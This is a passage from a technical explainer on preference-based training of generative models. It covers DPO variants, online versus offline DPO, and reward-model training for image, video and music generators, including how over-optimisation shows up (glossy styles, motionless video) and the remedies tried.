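IPO uses $g(z)=(z-1)^2$, which is lowest when the gap between winner and loser is 1 and rises beyond that. In the toy case with β = 1, training on "C beats A" would stop once the odds of C against A had risen from 1:6 to about 1:2.2. When judges are unanimous, the DPO loss, like a reward model's, keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the loser's probability towards zero whatever the value of β.

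SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses the hinge loss $g(z)=\max(0,1-z)$. A comparison stops affecting the generator once the gap reaches 1, but the loss doesn't reduce gaps larger than that. The original version compares the generator's log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, and adds an ordinary next-token loss on a good output to limit drift.

RRHF scores each output by its average log-probability per token. Each pair in the wrong order adds the difference between its two scores to the loss, and RRHF also adds a next-token loss on the best output. If each toy output is one token long, the scores start at −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and all three pairs are in the wrong order. The ranking part of the loss reaches zero as soon as C is the most likely output and A the least, however small the differences between their scores.

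PRO (preference ranking optimisation) uses the same average log-probabilities in place of rewards in the Plackett–Luce formula, and adds a next-token loss on the best output. The toy ranking C, B, A then starts with a probability of 0.1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.03, compared with 1/6 under DPO. PRO trains the model to make better outputs more likely than worse ones, while DPO trains it to raise their probability, relative to the reference model, more than that of worse ones. DPO can therefore leave a better output rare if the reference model almost never produces it, perhaps because it is unusually worded.

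### Using a reward model to label fresh samples

Developers can also combine the two approaches by fitting a reward model to human comparisons, using it to rank new samples from the generator, and training the generator on those rankings with a DPO-style loss. This avoids the policy gradient and the value network but still lets the generator learn from outputs no human has judged.

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) draws its training samples from an estimate of the penalised optimum. It samples outputs from the reference model and keeps each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. With β = 1, the toy version keeps every C, 37% of Bs and 14% of As, discarding about 71% of the draws. The kept outputs are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, which matches the optimum exactly. The reward model then labels pairs of the kept outputs for training.

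Online DPO samples from the generator as it changes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drew 25 outputs per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a comparison. The samples don't have to come from the latest version of the generator. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled from a copy updated only every few training steps, which it calls semi-online training. Many machines can then generate samples in parallel without waiting for each update.

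### How DPO compares with online methods

DPO outperformed PPO at summarization in its first tests. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. When Rafailov and colleagues gave the same models news articles, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human summaries and PPO won 26%.

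Later work suggests that such tests used a weak version of PPO. Xu and colleagues report that, with better settings, PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming contests. The changes that mattered most were normalising the advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the generator.

Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the algorithm and the source of the samples. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these effects using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained it on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after the mathematics training, and scores assigned by GPT-4o on two chat benchmarks after the training on user requests. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for response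 length.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, each ahead on some tests, and both clearly beat offline DPO. On mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. The source of the samples therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy gradient.

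The offline version here also learned from labels from the answer checker or the reward model, so the table measures the value of fresh samples, not of having a reward model. Part of the gap on user requests may also come from repetition. Training ran for 1,500 steps and a pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32, so the offline version trained on the same stored pairs about 47 times while the online version got new ones. The chat scores come from an AI judge, and the online generators' answers grew longer during training, probably because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

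Online DPO also beat offline DPO in image generation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), it scored 3 to 19 percentage points higher on all five measures of a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### DPO over-optimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its outputs can still get worse with more training. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the generator moved away from the reference model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, also fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fit them about equally well.

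The decline can begin early. When a small β let the 6.9-billion-parameter model drift far from the reference model, it performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the generator closer to the reference model than the other losses did, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with it.

These problems were hard to detect from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the generator's accuracy at picking the preferred output was almost unrelated to the quality of its own summaries. A developer can't tell from the loss alone when to stop training.

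The models, especially the smaller ones, again exaggerated length, among other features. But a penalty on length did not fix the over-optimisation, so length can't be the whole cause. Rafailov and colleagues think the over-optimisation happens because the loss leaves the model free to change the probability of outputs outside the comparisons. They trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences. With all three losses, the probability of both sequences fell, and a substantial share moved to sequences that were not in the comparison.

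A falling probability for the preferred output does not by itself mean that training has failed. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs first, so almost any change from that model makes those outputs less likely. In the summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as this probability fell.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

In theory, adding a reward model trained on the same comparisons shouldn't help. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the generator can represent the same rewards, and training is exact, RLHF and DPO produce the same generator. The reward model can only lose information about the judges' choices, and using it to label fresh samples adds no new human judgements.

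They then tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. The offline and online versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of steps. The reward model also started from that model, with one extra layer, and learned from the same human comparisons. Online DPO still won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same with less data. A round of online DPO also improved a generator that had already finished offline DPO.

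One explanation is that fresh samples help because they show the generator the outputs it currently tends to produce. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how samples with no new information could help. Perhaps redundant samples make it easier for training to find a solution that the original comparisons already determine, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, they had the reward model label samples for additional prompts, which nearly tripled the training data, but the win rate barely changed.

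Their objection doesn't apply to Lanchantin and colleagues' results. A program that checks answers adds new information each time it labels a sample, and a reward model trained on other comparisons can too, so fresh samples can help in both cases.

Another explanation is poor coverage. Offline comparisons may include few of the outputs that the generator moves towards, and the DPO loss can't restrain it there. But in earlier experiments that Swamy and colleagues cite, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap with online methods, and their own offline and online versions used the same form of regularisation. Coverage therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

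Online DPO might also do better because reward models make better use of varied data than generators do. The human comparisons came from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs drawn only from the fine-tuned starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved a generator already trained with offline DPO, which counts against this explanation. But when online DPO started from the fine-tuned model, it only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since the reward model was relabelling the same kind of samples. The result suggests that much of online DPO's usual lead comes from training on the generator's own samples, because the lead disappeared once offline DPO used such samples too.

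Other researchers had found that ordinary reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar outputs than the implicit reward in a DPO generator. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this by using both to choose the best of several samples. However, the ordinary reward models were also more accurate on familiar comparisons, so their accuracy on unfamiliar outputs can't be the root cause of their advantage, and something else made the reward easier to learn from the same data.

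Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is simpler than generating. A reward model for summaries might only need to learn that good ones are accurate and cover the main points, whereas a generator must learn which token to write next in every situation. DPO has to learn this harder skill directly from a limited number of comparisons. RLHF first learns a fairly simple reward, then searches only among the generators that score best on it. In support of this idea, a reward model much smaller than the generator chose among the generator's summaries about as well as a reward model of the generator's size.

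The proposal predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, which makes generation much simpler. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the output in the right order, as the measure of quality. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so the score had not reached its ceiling.

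Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better. A reward model that hasn't seen a post's human summary can only guess a generated summary's ROUGE-L score, and labels from a poor reward model wouldn't help under any of the explanations. The experiments are good evidence that the difficulty of judging matters, but they don't show that it matters more than fresh samples or coverage.

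Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have an even larger advantage on tasks that need long plans, such as those given to AI agents, but they did not test this. Collecting fresh samples for these tasks is also particularly resource-intensive, because each sample may require a long series of actions. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore uses offline DPO to train agents that carry out research. A language model scores several attempts at each task. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four comparisons per task, or about 21,000 in total.

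## Does the same pattern work for images and video?

Developers can train image and video generators against a learned reward, and their reward scores usually rise. How much people prefer the results is less certain than it is for text, because recent studies mostly measure success with reward models and automatic tests. The training algorithms also differ from those used for text, since most of these generators don't choose one token at a time.

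### From noise to a picture

Most image and video generators start from random noise and remove it gradually. To train a flow-matching model, a program takes a real image $x_0$, which is a long list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The mixture goes from the clean image at $t=0$ to pure noise at $t=1$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, $t$ and the prompt $c$. It learns to predict the velocity, $\epsilon-x_0$, which is the direction the mixture moves as the noise increases. The loss is the average of $\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2$.

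Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. Halfway between the image and the noise, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. To generate an image, a program starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards. From −0.4, one full step back gives −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8. In practice, many images could have produced the same noisy input, so a real network predicts an average over them, and the program takes many small steps with a new prediction at each. Diffusion models, which are slightly older, work in much the same way, but their samplers often add a little fresh noise at every step.

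The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. There is no such simple formula for the probability of a finished image, because many different sequences of noisy images could have led to it. But if the sampler is random, the probability of each step is easy to compute, because the network predicts an average for the next, slightly cleaner image and the program adds Gaussian noise of a known size.

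*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this to treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. The situation at each step is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

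where $t$ now counts the steps. The sum over steps replaces the sum over tokens.

The actions are continuous, so the gradient has a simple form. The log-probability of a step is $-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, where $\mu_\theta$ is the predicted average and $s$ is the size of the noise. Its gradient points from the predicted average towards the image the program sampled, so training moves the prediction towards noise that led to a good picture and away from noise that led to a bad one.

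The toy outputs A, B and C could be three pictures that differ only because of the noise at one step, which was −1, 0.5 and 1.2 in some direction. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their GRPO advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The average of advantage times noise is 0.90, so training moves the prediction in the positive direction. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes GRPO for these models as a search that uses random noise to estimate which way the reward increases.

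Sampling takes a lot of computation because the network has to process the whole picture at every step. LongCat-Video, which has 13.6 billion parameters, took 341.5 seconds on one H800 graphics processor to generate a 93-frame clip at low resolution in 50 steps. A group of four such clips would take about 23 minutes.

### Reward models that judge pictures

Developers build image reward models much as they build text ones, from people's choices between several images for the same prompt. ImageReward, from 2023, used about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. PickScore used more than 500,000 choices by website visitors judging images made from their own prompts. The second version of HPS (Human Preference Score) used about 800,000 choices, and the third, HPSv3, used more than a million.

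PickScore correctly predicted about 70% of held-out choices, slightly more than human experts did. InstructGPT's reward model had similar accuracy.

The motion in a video also has to look right. VideoAlign, a video reward model, gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matches the prompt. Many developers also use image reward models on single frames. In *TAGRPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored two frames per second with HPSv3 and averaged the scores. This average doesn't measure how the picture changes between frames.

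LongCat-Video's developers combined three rewards, for visual quality, motion and the match with the prompt. For visual quality, they scored every frame with HPSv3 under the general prompt "A high-quality image". They also scored the frames against the actual caption, but used only the best 30% of them, because a clip whose content changes will not match its caption throughout. For motion and the match with the prompt, they fine-tuned versions of VideoAlign on their own annotations. The motion model gave higher scores to particular colours, so they trained and ran it on greyscale video.

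### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), from 2023, came in two versions. One is REINFORCE, and the other reuses each batch of samples for several gradient steps, as PPO does. DPOK, from the same year, added a KL penalty. The penalty is easy to compute for a single denoising step because the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance. It therefore penalises the squared difference between the generator's and the reference model's predicted velocities.

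DDPO needs a random sampler, but flow-matching models normally use a deterministic one. The starting noise then determines the whole picture, and no step has a probability that training could raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solved this by adding randomness without changing the overall distribution of images. From the predicted velocity, the program can estimate the noise still in the picture, $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$. A step of length Δ then becomes

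$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt\Delta\,z$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it to add. The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes some extra noise, and the last puts the same amount back.

For example, at $t=0.5$ the noise in the mixture has a variance of 0.25. If the program adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.04, the third term first shrinks the old noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.46, which leaves a variance of 0.212. The fresh noise then brings the total variance back to about 0.25. The match becomes exact as the steps get smaller, provided the predicted velocity is right. The same starting noise can now lead to different pictures, which GRPO can compare.

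Flow-GRPO also generated its training images in only 10 steps, which made them rougher than the images users would see but still good enough to rank. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised the score on GenEval from 63% to 95%. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt. Accuracy at writing a requested text inside the picture rose from 59% to 92%. A program can check both tasks, so these results show that the algorithm works, but not that people like the pictures.

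The reward is given only at the end, and Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage, although early steps settle the layout and late ones the details. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) therefore made only one step random for each group. All the pictures in a group share the same path up to that step and follow the deterministic sampler afterwards, so any difference in reward comes from the noise at that step. Training used only the first half of the steps, where noise changes the picture most. LongCat-Video's developers also randomised a single early step. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler instead of converting it to a random one.

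### Backpropagation through the reward

Unlike the tokens of a text, the pixels of an image change smoothly with the network's parameters. The reward in turn changes smoothly with the pixels, so the chain rule gives the gradient directly:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

Policy gradient methods use one number, the reward, for a whole picture. Backpropagating through the reward model also gives the direction in which each pixel should change, which is far more information per sample. ReFL, an early method that does this, was published together with ImageReward.

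One drawback is that the program has to keep in memory the intermediate results of every denoising step it backpropagates through, so developers often include only some of the steps. The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out a person's verdict or a program that reads the text in a picture. The gradient also reflects any errors in the reward model. If a faint texture that nobody would notice raises the score, backpropagation will find it sooner than random trials would.

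### DPO for diffusion models

Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to a stored set of human choices between images. The DPO loss needs the probability of each finished image, which isn't available, so the method uses the denoising error instead. A generator that predicts the velocity accurately for noisy versions of an image is, roughly, one that gives the image a high probability. If $e_\theta(x)$ is the generator's average squared error on image $x$ and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's, the loss becomes

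$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\big(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)-e_\theta(x_w)\big)-\big(e_{\text{ref}}(x_l)-e_\theta(x_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ is the other one and β includes a constant for scale. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both. If training lowers the error on the winner to 0.45 and raises it on the loser to 0.52, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. But errors of 0.52 and 0.60 give −0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08, a slightly better result for a generator that has become worse at denoising both images. This is the image version of a problem that DPO has with text, where the probability of the preferred output can fall during training.

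Zhou and colleagues also point out that Diffusion-DPO collects no new samples, so the stored images gradually stop resembling what the generator produces. New samples helped in the Stable Diffusion experiments with online DPO.

### Weighting the denoising loss by reward

A newer group of methods keeps the reward and the fresh samples but avoids step probabilities. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, generate a picture, score it, mix it with new noise and apply the ordinary training loss, multiplied by a reward $r$ that can be positive or negative:

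$$r\,\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2$$

The first term of RVM's loss pulls the predicted velocity towards pictures with a positive reward and pushes it away from those with a negative reward. An optional second term keeps the generator near an anchor, such as the original model. RVM needs only the finished picture, so it can use a fast deterministic sampler. Several other recent methods, including DiffusionNFT and RAM, are versions of the same loss.

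The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and prompts that specify text to appear in the picture. RVM reached 95% text accuracy, compared with 92% for Flow-GRPO, and an average PickScore of 23.03, compared with 22.41. Both measures were also part of the training reward. ImageReward wasn't, so its rise from 0.95 to 1.34 is better evidence that the pictures improved. However, ImageReward and PickScore were trained on similar human choices and may share biases. The Flow-GRPO figures also come from an earlier paper, not a new run.

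### Two results on video

For video, Choi and colleagues trained Wan 2.1, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, for 90 rounds. Its overall score rose from 76.0 to 84.1 on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality and how well clips match their prompts. DanceGRPO, a method close to Flow-GRPO, scored 79.5 in another team's experiments. RVM took about 525 hours of processor time, and the researchers estimate that DanceGRPO would need about 6,200.

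The improvement is smaller when compared with how people normally use the model. Most users turn on classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance and no reward training, Wan 2.1 already scored 83.1. RVM scored one point higher, but its score for matching the prompt was lower, at 76.3 against 80.6. However, RVM's generator doesn't use guidance, so it runs the network once per step instead of twice. Reward training worked here partly by building the effect of guidance into the model.

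LongCat-Video is the larger case. After pretraining the model and fine-tuning it on selected clips, its developers ran GRPO for about 500 rounds, with 64 prompts per round and four videos per prompt, or about 128,000 videos in total. Human annotators then compared the finished model with its rivals on 500 prompts. On overall quality, it won 242 comparisons with PixVerse-V5, a commercial model, and lost 246. It beat Wan 2.2, an open model, and lost to Google's Veo 3.

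These comparisons show that a model trained this way can compete with commercial ones, but not how much the reward contributed, because the rivals also differ in size, data and design. In a separate test, where the models animated a given picture, LongCat-Video had the highest rating of the four models for visual quality (3.27 out of 5) but the lowest for motion (3.59).

Models that animate a given picture seem harder to improve with these methods. Wang and colleagues applied DanceGRPO to two strong models of this kind, and even the reward did not rise consistently. When Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels, a weaker model, with Flow-GRPO, its overall score fell from 81.7 to 78.0. RVM, DiffusionNFT and RAM all raised the score to between 86.2 and 86.6, so the failure is at least partly due to the algorithm.

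### What over-optimisation looks like

In still images, over-optimisation tends to give every picture the same polished style, often with saturated colours and strange textures, while the score keeps rising. If the reward model scores glossy pictures slightly higher, it does so for every prompt, and the generator learns to make even a pencil sketch glossy. The pictures generated for a single prompt also become less varied, which *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) aims to prevent.

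In video, the clearest sign of this pattern is that things stop moving. LongCat-Video's developers saw this when they trained against HPSv3 alone. Choi and colleagues trained Wan 2.1 against three mixtures of rewards and measured the effect with Dynamic Degree, the VBench score for how much a video moves.

| Rewards used in training | VBench overall | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no guidance) | 76.0 | 54.2 |
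| VideoAlign | 71.0 | 2.8 |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 80.4 | 5.6 |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and a reward for movement | 84.1 | 75.0 |

With the second mixture, the overall score rose by more than four points while the videos lost about nine tenths of their movement. Someone who checked only the overall score would have counted this run as a success. The videos probably became stiller because moving objects blur and distort, so a nearly frozen clip has cleaner frames.

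LongCat-Video's developers report that their motion reward counteracted the effect. Choi and colleagues also included a motion reward in their mixtures, from VideoAlign, but it didn't help, possibly because VideoAlign scores how smooth and natural the movement is, and a still video contains no bad movement. LongCat-Video's reward was trained on the company's own annotations, and the company's rating guidelines list prolonged stillness as a fault.

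The reward that did restore movement measures how far things shift between frames. Dynamic Degree measures almost the same thing, so its jump to 75 mainly shows that training increased what the reward measures. The videos also had more movement than the original model's did with guidance (65.3), but more movement isn't always better. A video of a sleeping cat, for example, should have very little. The rise in the overall score is somewhat better evidence of improvement, though Dynamic Degree counts towards that score too.

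### Causes and remedies

One cause researchers have identified is how GRPO scales its advantages. In *AdaGRPO*, Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how well the generator already did on them. Training on medium-difficulty prompts worked best, training on the hardest was hardly better than training on a random selection, and training on the easiest made the generator much worse. On an easy prompt, all the pictures are probably about equally good, so the differences in score are mostly the reward model's errors, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. AdaGRPO keeps a running average of the generator's rewards and trains on the prompts closest to that average.

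LongCat-Video addresses the same weakness by subtracting each group's mean from its scores, then dividing by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. Suppose one prompt's pictures score 0, 1 and 2 and another's score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Ordinary GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Dividing by the largest deviation instead gives the second group −0.012, 0 and 0.012, so near-ties have almost no influence on training.

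Luo (2026), in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, found two further causes in methods that weight the denoising loss by reward. In these methods, subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, as intended, only if the network's velocity $v_\theta$ equals $v_q$, the velocity that matches the samples it is learning from. Otherwise, the baseline adds a push proportional to $b\,(v_\theta-v_q)$. A positive baseline moves the network further from the samples, whatever their quality, and a small mismatch can grow until training collapses. Mismatches are common because developers often generate samples with guidance or reuse old ones.

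The other cause is that the training samples come from a sampler with few steps, which gives them coarse textures. The generator learns this coarseness along with whatever earned the reward. Luo's remedy trains an additional network to estimate $v_q$, which cancels the push from the baseline, and keeps the generator close to the original model instead of the rough samples. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method scored 0.87 on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, without collapsing. It learned nearly three times as fast as three competing methods.

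Luo's remedy addresses instability and rough textures, but it would not correct a reward model that prefers glossy or motionless pictures. Combining several rewards can help with that, as it did for LongCat-Video, if at least one of them penalises the fault. Many developers have dropped a more general safeguard, which is to anchor the generator to the original model. Zhou and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero to keep training stable, as DanceGRPO's developers had done, and Choi and colleagues trained their main video model without an anchor. In Choi's tests, anchoring the generator to the guided original model raised the score for matching the prompt from 76.3 to 78.9 and lowered the overall score by only 0.2 points.

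## Does the same pattern work for music, speech and molecules?

The pattern also works for music and speech, where listeners have usually preferred the trained generator's output to the original generator's. Researchers have also used it to steer molecule and protein generators. In most of these fields, though, comparing samples is slow or requires an expert, so developers base much of the reward on automatic scores or laboratory measurements.

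### MusicRL: learning from listeners' votes

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained Google's music generator MusicLM on votes from its users. They believed this was the first attempt to improve an audio generator with human feedback at scale. The system is now dated, since it produced 30-second clips and newer generators produce whole songs. It remains a useful example because the researchers tested each reward separately on listeners.

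A second of recorded music contains tens of thousands of numbers, too many to predict one by one. MusicLM therefore works with audio tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. Semantic tokens describe the music's long-term structure, and acoustic tokens describe how it sounds. The generator predicts both kinds in a single sequence, so the policy gradient works as it does for text. A separate model, which reinforcement learning left unchanged, fills in the finest acoustic detail.

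Google offered MusicLM on a public website. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. The site gave no instructions on how to choose, because the researchers wanted to capture people's overall taste. They kept only votes from users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these votes. The model predicted the votes no better than chance when they trained it from scratch, but it reached 60% accuracy on 15,000 held-out comparisons when they started from MusicLM's weights. The team then listened to 156 of the pairs and agreed with the users 60% of the time, whereas OpenAI's labellers and researchers had agreed on 77% of summaries.

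Cideron and colleagues trained one version of MusicLM against this reward, using REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a KL term. They trained another against two other rewards. The first measures how well the music matches the prompt, using MuLan, a model trained on music paired with text. The second predicts how people would rate the sound quality from 1 to 5, regardless of the music. They trained a final version first on these two rewards and then on the users' votes. Experienced listeners then compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison. The win rates below leave out ties.

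| Reward used in training | Win rate against MusicLM (%) | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | – | 3.07 |
| Users' votes | 74 | 3.54 |
| Text match and sound quality | 83 | 3.54 |
| Text match and sound quality, then users' votes | 87 | 3.82 |

When raters directly compared the version trained on text match and sound quality with the one trained on users' votes, the two did about equally well and had identical average ratings, so the 83% win rate doesn't show that the first reward is better. The test also suited the version with the higher win rate, because raters were told to consider the match with the prompt and the sound quality as well as the overall appeal.

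Users seem to have paid little attention to their prompts. The clip that matched the prompt better, as scored by MuLan, won the user's vote only 51.6% of the time, and the reward model was about as accurate without the prompt as with it. The clip with the higher predicted sound quality won 53.3% of the time. The votes therefore contained information that the other two rewards lacked, which helps explain why the combined version did best.

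Over-optimisation began after fewer than 2,000 training steps with the reward based on users' votes, compared with around 10,000 with the other rewards. Training beyond that point made the clips match the prompt much less closely. The researchers chose which checkpoint to test partly by listening to its clips, so the 74% depends on human supervision as well as on the reward.

### How a reward that is right 60% of the time can help

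The reward model may already be as accurate as it can be. Its 60% accuracy measures agreement with single votes, and votes on music are noisy. Raters agreed with each other 60% of the time. By the same reasoning as for InstructGPT's labellers, that puts the highest achievable accuracy somewhere between 60% and 72%. The agreement rate comes from only 156 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%.

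Selection also turns a weak signal into a larger improvement. Suppose that quality and score are both normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. The higher-scoring of two clips is then the better one with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 between score and quality. The highest-scoring of 16 clips scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average, so its expected quality is 0.31 × 1.77 ≈ 0.55 standard deviations above average. It would beat an ordinary clip about 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection over many thousands of samples, and random errors in the scores of individual clips mostly cancel out, unlike a consistent bias.

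A reward model also tends to be more reliable when it gives two clips very different scores. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports this pattern for an open reward model for music. The model picked the preferred clip in 70.9% of held-out comparisons overall, but its accuracy rose from about 46% for pairs with nearly equal scores to about 97% for pairs with the widest gaps. Some of the pairs with the widest gaps were easier to judge because the researchers had built them from songs with clearly different expert ratings.

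In MusicRL, training on users' votes raised the average reward score from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 3 predicts a win rate of about 95%, but the win rate among raters was 74%. The reward seems to have been right that the music improved but to have overestimated by how much. However, the raters heard output from a checkpoint partway through training, when the score may not have risen by the full amount.

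### Music generation since MusicRL

TuneJury used about 17,500 comparisons from four public collections, far fewer than MusicRL needed. Kim and colleagues trained only a small network with 2.8 million parameters, which takes the outputs of frozen, pretrained audio and text models as input. They then raised the scores of two open generators by adjusting the noise from which each clip starts. TangoFlux, which had lower initial scores, also came closer to a reference set of music and matched its prompts better. A small version of Stable Audio Open already scored well, and it got worse on both measures as its scores rose.

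A reward model trained on older systems may also score everything from a new one too high or too low. Kim and colleagues correct this separately for each system, using about 4% of the comparisons that retraining would need. The correction matters most for comparing systems, since adding a constant to all of one generator's scores doesn't change the advantages used to train it.

*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes a 120-million-parameter generator trained with TuneJury's scores. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the highest-scoring tenth of samples, a method similar to RAFT. A short round of preference tuning afterwards produced no gain distinguishable from noise.

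Other developers avoid collecting human comparisons. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) cites the amount of human annotation that MusicRL required, and instead builds its training pairs from automatic scores for text match, audio quality and semantic consistency. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses automatic scores, but for general sound, where the team found no large, reliable collection of preferences. Most of the improvement came from better training captions, which raised TangoFlux's score for text match from 0.33 to 0.55. GRPO raised it only to 0.57, which is within the margin of error, even though this score was part of the reward.

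Some commercial work still uses human preferences. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from Alibaba with nearly 25 billion parameters that produces songs of up to five minutes. Its developers collected human preferences on musicality, lyric accuracy and the match with the prompt, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each. Because WanSong is a flow-matching model, they could use methods from image generation. They trained it first with DPO, which covers every noise level and so helps with the overall structure of a song. They then used ReFL, which backpropagates through the reward model but works only at low noise levels. ReFL mainly improves fine detail, and the developers consider it easier for the generator to exploit.

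Alibaba measured musicality with its own model, trained on 80,000 songs annotated by people. Alibaba's WanSong scored 5.49 out of 10, and its commercial rival Suno v5.5 scored 4.31. On SongEval, a public scorer, WanSong's lead in musicality was much smaller, 4.55 against 4.28, and the older Suno v5 scored 4.56. WanSong's large lead therefore depends on Alibaba's own scorer. Chen and colleagues don't compare the songs before and after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the learned rewards contributed.

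### Speech: accuracy, similarity and naturalness

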